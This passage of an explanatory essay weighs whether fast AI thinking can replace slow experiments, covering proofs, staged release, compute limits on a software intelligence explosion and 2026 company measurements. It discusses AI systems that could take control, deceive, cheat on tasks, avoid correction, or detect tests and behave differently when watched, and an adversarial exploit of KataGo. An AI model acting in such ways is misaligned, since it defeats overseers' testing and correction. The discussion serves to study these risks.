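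The ban on nuclear tests is political and could end. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy does the testing, that many kinds of tests involve no nuclear explosion, and that later government statements did not clarify what the president meant. No nuclear explosion seems to have followed. On 30 September 2026 NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the weapons, announced an underground experiment with chemical explosives. It was meant to help detect nuclear tests that a country muffles by setting them off in a large cavern, as the United States says China did in June 2020.

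In *Experts*, Losey (2025) reports that specialists who opposed a return to nuclear testing thought other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. This bears directly on the bottleneck argument. China has carried out about 45 tests, and although it can buy fast computers and hire clever people, it cannot use them to calculate what it would have learned from a thousand.

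### Proof and what it leaves out

A mathematical proof could avoid the three billion hours, because it covers every possible input at once. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they could not yet do so for any problem.

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof about the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, and it controls what every other program may access. They specified precisely how the kernel should behave, then proved, with a computer checking each step, that its 8,700 lines of C, a programming language, always behave that way. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash or write to the wrong piece of memory, whatever request a program makes. Of the ways to show that a design works, proof gains the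 most from fast thinking. The seL4 project took about twenty person-years, which would be about ten minutes' work for one engineer thinking a million times faster.

The proof applies to a real machine only if its assumptions are true. The first proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C into instructions for a processor, made no mistakes, though later work removed that assumption for some processors. The first proof also assumed that a few hundred lines of hand-written low-level code and the code that starts the machine were correct, and that the hardware worked as its manual described. In 2014 researchers showed that in many memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in the row next to it. This can happen even if the kernel has no errors, so a proof about the kernel cannot rule it out. The proof also does not rule out one program learning another's secrets by timing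 how long operations take.

A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong thing. Klein's group could write down what a kernel should do because people had been designing kernels for decades and a kernel deals only with other software. For a shield, the corresponding theorem would be that it destroys every replicator and harms nothing else. To state it, somebody has to define "replicator" and "harm" in terms of what a machine smaller than a cell can detect, and to describe the soil it moves through. Fast designers could prove a great deal about such a description, but someone would still have to dig up soil and examine it to find out whether the description was accurate.

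### Margins, walls and small steps

Engineers managed for centuries without proofs or billions of hours of tests, partly by making things stronger than necessary. This works when a system weakens gradually and the engineer knows what strains it. A rope that holds two tonnes will hold one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that there is no such guarantee for software, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. A program that handles a thousand messages a second may fail on a single message arriving at midnight on 29 February. In this respect, a machine that has to recognise things is more like the program than the rope.

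An engineer who contains a replicator behind a wall that no machine of its kind can cut does not need to know everything the replicator might do, and a wall is simple enough to test. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 10,000 times would fail together only once in a hundred million. But the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment show that assuming independence is unsafe, and an earthquake or a careless technician may defeat both barriers at once. Testing a shield in containment also cannot show that it is ready for release, for the reason Offutt gave about greenhouses.

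With staged release, engineers accept that they will learn from use and try to limit the harm done while learning. Paoletto writes that Waymo starts on closed courses and then moves to public roads in phases. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues against holding cars back until they are nearly perfect. Human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016, so delaying safer cars also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared release dates under many assumptions and found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting.

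That reasoning depends on features of cars that a shield might lack. One bad car can do only so much damage, the company can recall all of them within hours, and people are already dying on the roads without them. A shield that copied itself, or that hid in every cubic metre of soil, would be hard to recall. It would also save no one until somebody released a dangerous replicator. The earlier proposal to spread detectors that only report what they would have attacked is one of the more promising forms of staged release, because their mistakes would do almost no harm.

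### When an opponent chooses the trial

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble later use. An intelligent opponent makes sure that they do not.

Imagine a spam filter that wrongly lets through one message in a billion. Testers who fed it a hundred million ordinary messages would probably see no failures. But a spammer who finds a message that gets through will send it to everyone, and the failure rate will rise to nearly 100%, although the filter hasn't changed. The defender needed to know whether such messages exist and how hard they are to find, but the tests only measured how common they are among ordinary messages.

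KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and it won more than 97 per cent of their games. The second program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, a position that had hardly ever come up in its training games. Human players learned the trick and used it successfully. KataGo's developers then trained it against the trick, but researchers found new versions that still worked.

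So a defence needs a different kind of evidence. A proof works against an opponent as long as its assumptions hold, but a clever opponent will look for one that fails. Without a proof, defenders usually pay people to attack the system and see how long they take. If a hundred skilled attackers fail for a year, the defender has some evidence that the system can withstand attackers of that skill for a year. Against an attacker who thinks a million times faster, the same result covers only about half a minute, because the attacker can do a year's thinking in that time. Fast thinking could therefore weaken the evidence for a defence even as it helps to build the defence, unless the defender's test attackers are as fast as the real ones.

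### Getting alignment right the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligent designers could manage with few experiments, and they see this as part of the danger. But they make a version of the testing argument about the design of AI systems. They argue that alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, has to work the first time it really matters.

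They argue that developers can test a system as much as they like while it is too weak to overpower them, because they can correct any misbehavior and try again. At some point a system will be strong enough to take control and keep it. If its alignment then fails, nobody will be able to correct it. The developers' methods will by then have been shown to work only on systems that could not take control. Testing how a system behaves when it could take over requires giving it the chance to do so. That makes the test a forbidden experiment in Offutt's sense, for the same reason as releasing replicators to test a shield.

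Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, answered an earlier statement of the argument in 2022. He did not dispute that there would be a first time, but he argued that researchers would have practice before they reached it. Weaker systems can deceive people, cheat on tasks and try to avoid correction, and researchers can study this behavior while the damage is small. They can also deliberately train systems to misbehave and see which methods catch them. If each generation of systems is only a little more capable than the last, researchers might learn nearly everything they need to know from the generation just before the dangerous one.

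Both sides agree that practice is useful, but they disagree about how much of it will still apply once a system can outwit its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many things to change at once at that point, and they note that space probes have failed on their first flight after years of ground tests. Engineers had a good theory of rockets by then, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's aims form. Littlewood and Strigini met the same difficulty with ordinary software. They found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, so they could not calculate how much experience with one should increase trust in the next. The weapons laboratories overcame a similar problem, but they could calibrate their partial experiments against full explosions, and no AI developer has a record of past takeovers to use in the same way. Christiano's reply gives a persuasive reason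 to expect many failures to appear early, but it is less reassuring about a failure that appears only when a system has good reason to think it would succeed.

Researchers can try to fake that situation by putting a system in a simulated company, leaving a password where it can find it, and watching what it does. The result is useful only if the system behaves the same way outside the test, and that can't safely be assumed even of a car. From about 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the standard emissions test, partly from the movements of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road some of these cars emitted up to forty times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Even if they had passed the laboratory test a million times, the regulator could not have used the rule of three to draw conclusions about their emissions on the road. Researchers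 found the discrepancy by fitting cars with instruments and measuring their emissions on the road.

AI systems can now often recognise a test without being programmed to. Suppose a developer runs two models through a hundred scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program. The older model uses passwords from outside the sandbox in forty scenarios and the newer one in three, but the newer model's output also includes more remarks that it is probably being tested.

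The drop from forty to three might mean that the newer model is better behaved, that it more often detects that it is being watched, or some of each. Running more scenarios of the same kind would measure the newer model's rate more precisely but wouldn't help decide between these explanations. Researchers can compare runs in which the model writes that it suspects it is being watched with runs in which it doesn't, though a model may suspect this without writing it down. They can also monitor the model in ordinary use, as the people with instruments did for the diesel cars. That works when a developer can survive discovering the misbehaviour late, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about cases where it can't.

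## AI research, where the experiments run on computers

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so nobody has to wait for a patient to recover or a crop to ripen. A developer can run thousands of sandbox scenarios in a day, for example. Fast thinkers might therefore get further in this field than in most others before they need facts that can only be gathered slowly in the outside world. If AI systems can keep improving AI systems inside a data centre, the knowledge bottleneck may not limit them until they are already far better than people at choosing experiments and learning from them.

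In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI software, and AI progress would accelerate without more hardware. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers, running on a fixed set of chips, need a year to make their own software twice as efficient. The same chips can then run 2,000 of them. If the next doubling takes 1,500 researcher-years of work, they finish it in nine months and progress speeds up. If it takes 3,000 because the easy ideas have been used up, they need eighteen months and progress slows down.

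This example counts only thinking. AI researchers also have to try out their ideas, and that takes chips too.

### Why computing power could set the pace

The usual experiment is a training run, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network predicts its training data well. To test a change, a researcher trains one small network with it and one without it, then compares them. The researcher repeats the comparison at several sizes to judge whether the change will also improve a full-sized model.

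Suppose a run takes 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish it in 29 days, and a hundred such chips would finish it in about seven hours if the work divides cleanly among them. So the main limit on AI experiments is the supply of computing power, which researchers call compute.

AI experiments use a great deal of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research compute for the final training runs of its models and the other 90 per cent for experiments.

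The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that the computing power available for experiments would limit it. Machine learning researchers can seldom work out in advance whether a change will help, so they have to test it. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips could plan their experiments better, but past some point they would have to wait for chips to run them on. As the easy ideas ran out, each further improvement would need more experiments than the last.

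Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight a measures how much compute matters at present, and r measures substitutability, or how well an increase in one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

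If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1, Y approaches a^(1/r) but never exceeds it. The table uses a = 0.5 and shows how much faster progress becomes as labour grows.

| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
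| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

At r = −1, the formula is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half testing. Values of r closer to zero describe researchers who can change their methods to need less compute.

The answer therefore depends mostly on r, which nobody has measured well. Epoch AI, the research institute that made the objection in this form, borrowed its value from a study of American factories, which put r at about −0.4 for workers and machines. If AI research were similar, no number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress even sixfold. The ceiling also depends on the weight a. At the same r, it is about 20 times the current speed if a is 0.3 and only 2.4 times if a is 0.7.

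### How far thinking can replace compute

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to an explosion, but he expects r to be closer to zero in AI research than in factories.

One reason is that the factory studies cover only small changes. They typically compare cases where the ratio of workers to machines differs by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change the ratio of thinking to compute by a factor of thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six, which is already above the ceiling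 for r = −0.4, though guesses from eight people are weak evidence.

Another reason is that organisations adapt. If a factory suddenly doubles its staff, the new workers wait for machines, but over the years its managers find ways to use the extra workers. Studies over longer periods do tend to find values of r closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and design better ones, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in *TasteVal*.

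Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, and that better software lets the same chips run more of them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that the informative experiments are those close in size to the largest models, so they need more computing power as the models grow. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer of these experiments, yet progress did not slow.

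A reader of Davidson's article doubted that this history settles the question. A company whose spending on training a model has risen from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of its largest run, for half the cost of that run. Companies kept paying for large experiments, so those experiments could have been essential all along. Davidson still thought companies had increased the size of their largest runs faster than their total compute, but he was not confident of it.

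Another reader imagined an AI company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose staff thought ten times more slowly and were no better than OpenAI's average researcher. The company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, perhaps ten times more slowly. The reader argued that it would be a strange coincidence if faster thinking stopped helping at exactly the speed of human researchers.

Davidson found this persuasive but saw a possible answer. The slow company could not write code fast enough to keep its chips busy, so it would have no use for more of them, but researchers at real AI companies constantly ask for more compute. That suggests people already think fast enough for compute to limit their progress, though it doesn't show how much they would gain by thinking faster.

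He also pointed out that some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, a limit that extra chips might not remove. This is the R × t in the testing formula. Each training step also starts from the result of the previous one, so adding chips shortens a run only up to a point.

Davidson's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would therefore hardly slow the early part of an explosion. This slightly understates the slowdown, because with a thousand times the labour, r = −0.2 gives a tenfold speed-up, compared with 32-fold at r = 0. He put the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, defining it as a year in which better software, without new hardware, improves AI systems as much as 100,000 times more training compute would. His range for r relies heavily on his view that a ceiling on the speed-up below tenfold is implausible, which he bases on conversations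 with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. He accepts that a sceptic could reject that view.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' purchases to try to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have shifted strongly towards it.

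Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with 27 yearly observations in all. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, s, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. It converts to the earlier number by

r = (s − 1)/s,

so any s above 1 means that there is no ceiling. They found s = 2.58, or r = 0.61, which is good news for anyone who expects an explosion.

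They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as each operation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of s was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative s, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows with it.

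Data from the same companies over the same years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The first conclusion is also less certain than it looks, because s fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way. They call this result similar, but it is below the dividing line of 1, although its margin of error includes 1. It corresponds to r = −0.12 and, if a is 0.5, to a ceiling of about 325, which would not matter for a long time.

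The deeper problem with the second answer is that nobody had figures for each company's research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so little can be learned from the data about what happens when that number changes. They warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

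Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, then compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether each improvement pays for the next

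Even with plenty of compute for experiments, progress accelerates only if each improvement in AI systems helps enough with finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues estimated this threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI system's results on many tests into a single measure of ability. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

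The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and may not have sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have taken about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

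*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of improvement. AI systems can learn to do a larger share of research tasks, and they can do the tasks they have already mastered with less compute. An intelligence explosion needs both, because the tasks that still need people would limit progress if AI systems only became more efficient, and a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more work if they only took on more tasks.

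Tadepalli estimates that the first kind of improvement is probably fast enough for an explosion, while the second is near the threshold. Each doubling of research effort yields about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, and an explosion requires more than 1. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, and including it would make an explosion less likely.

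Training compute may matter for another reason. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that improvements in algorithms have mostly helped large models. By one estimate, these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest training runs, but only 1.5 in small ones. If so, small experiments could miss improvements that show up only at full size, which would weaken Davidson's hope of relying on small runs. Better algorithms might also stop helping if companies stopped training larger models. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their employers wanted them, in which case they could look for other kinds if chips became scarce.

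### What AI companies measured in 2026

By late 2026 there was direct evidence from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the first of two posts with that main title, reported in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress would probably not increase as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

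eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out one difficulty in reading the figures. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also acquired much more compute. Without knowing how many experiments the same researchers would have run on the new chips without AI agents, nobody can say how much the agents contributed.

The second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November and measured how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without human help finished 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An agent that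 watches a training run frees a researcher to do something else, but the run takes as long as before. These success rates therefore show how much labour AI can supply, but not how much faster the research goes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed of AI progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4.

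*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Readers cannot check METR's judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

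METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI systems may be less than a year from fully running their own improvement, if the trend simply continues. But a doubling of speed is too small to distinguish between the rival values of r. With compute fixed, the formula implies that doubling the speed takes four times as much labour if r is 0 and a little over five times as much if r is −0.4, and nobody can measure research labour that precisely. A tenfold speed-up would be much more informative, because it takes 100 times the labour if r is 0, about 800 times if r is −0.2, and is impossible if r is −0.4. Anthropic's compute was also growing throughout, so the company has not tested what happens when compute stops growing.

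### From AI research to the physical world

An explosion in AI research could produce systems that are excellent at AI research but much less capable at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the broader abilities most of the economy needs. A designer of active shields, for example, needs facts about soil and beetles that a training run does not generate.

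Reed doubts that better sample efficiency can make up for missing data, and he expects this gap to last. He argues that AI systems get good at what they practise. They can practise programming inside a data centre because the work is code, which a computer can run. He thinks that for most other jobs they will have to practise in the real world, slowly and at some expense.

Reed's first objection to simulated practice, the obvious alternative, is that AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether the simulation was any good. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He notes that even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. A system that improved itself against thousands of such tests might get better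 at passing them without getting better at the work.

Reed's second objection is that some of the information does not exist yet. What customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they have not made, so it can't be looked up for a simulator. He compares this to a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within minutes.

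Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers that arguments like Reed's confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, the learning program that Google DeepMind used for chess, also mastered Go when it practised that instead. Similarly, human brains evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. AI researchers might therefore invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs, and then apply it to unfamiliar jobs. They could develop it on programming and mathematics, then check whether it also works on computer games, accounting software and a few tasks outside the data centre.

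Forethought suggests that the examples could come from a thousand people in each job, who would record their screens and wear cameras for four months. This would give an AI system about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such recordings with a system that could later work for their competitors, but Forethought expects many to agree in return for a high price or exclusive use of the system. It thinks AI could learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

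Forethought expects missing data to slow the intelligence explosion. AI companies now improve their training data partly by paying human experts for examples of good work. Once AI systems are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, which takes more thought and more compute. AI systems can also learn today's methods from the millions of pages people have written about them, but when a system invents a new method, the next system will have no textbooks on it to learn from.

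Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, and does not think they would stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would have taken eight, four and two months. If missing data makes each take 1.5 times as long, they take twelve, six and three months, and each is still faster than the last. This assumes that the slowdown factor stays the same. If it rose from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each advance would take twelve months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant factor, but no measurements.

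AlphaZero also had easier conditions for learning than most real jobs offer. It learned chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself, and could do the same with Go because a computer can apply the rules of either game perfectly. Its success shows that a learning method can carry over to a new subject when practice in that subject is very easy to generate. Humans support Forethought's argument better, since they learn new trades from little practice, though a trainee surgeon still needs years of operations.

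Reed and Forethought agree that an AI system will need data from outside the data centre. They disagree mainly about how much it can get and how quickly. Forethought's plan seems workable for jobs that people already do, if employers cooperate. A system could watch a thousand laboratory technicians and learn to prepare samples as well as they do, but the recordings would contain no results from experiments the technicians had not run. No one has ever operated an active shield, so there are no operators to record.
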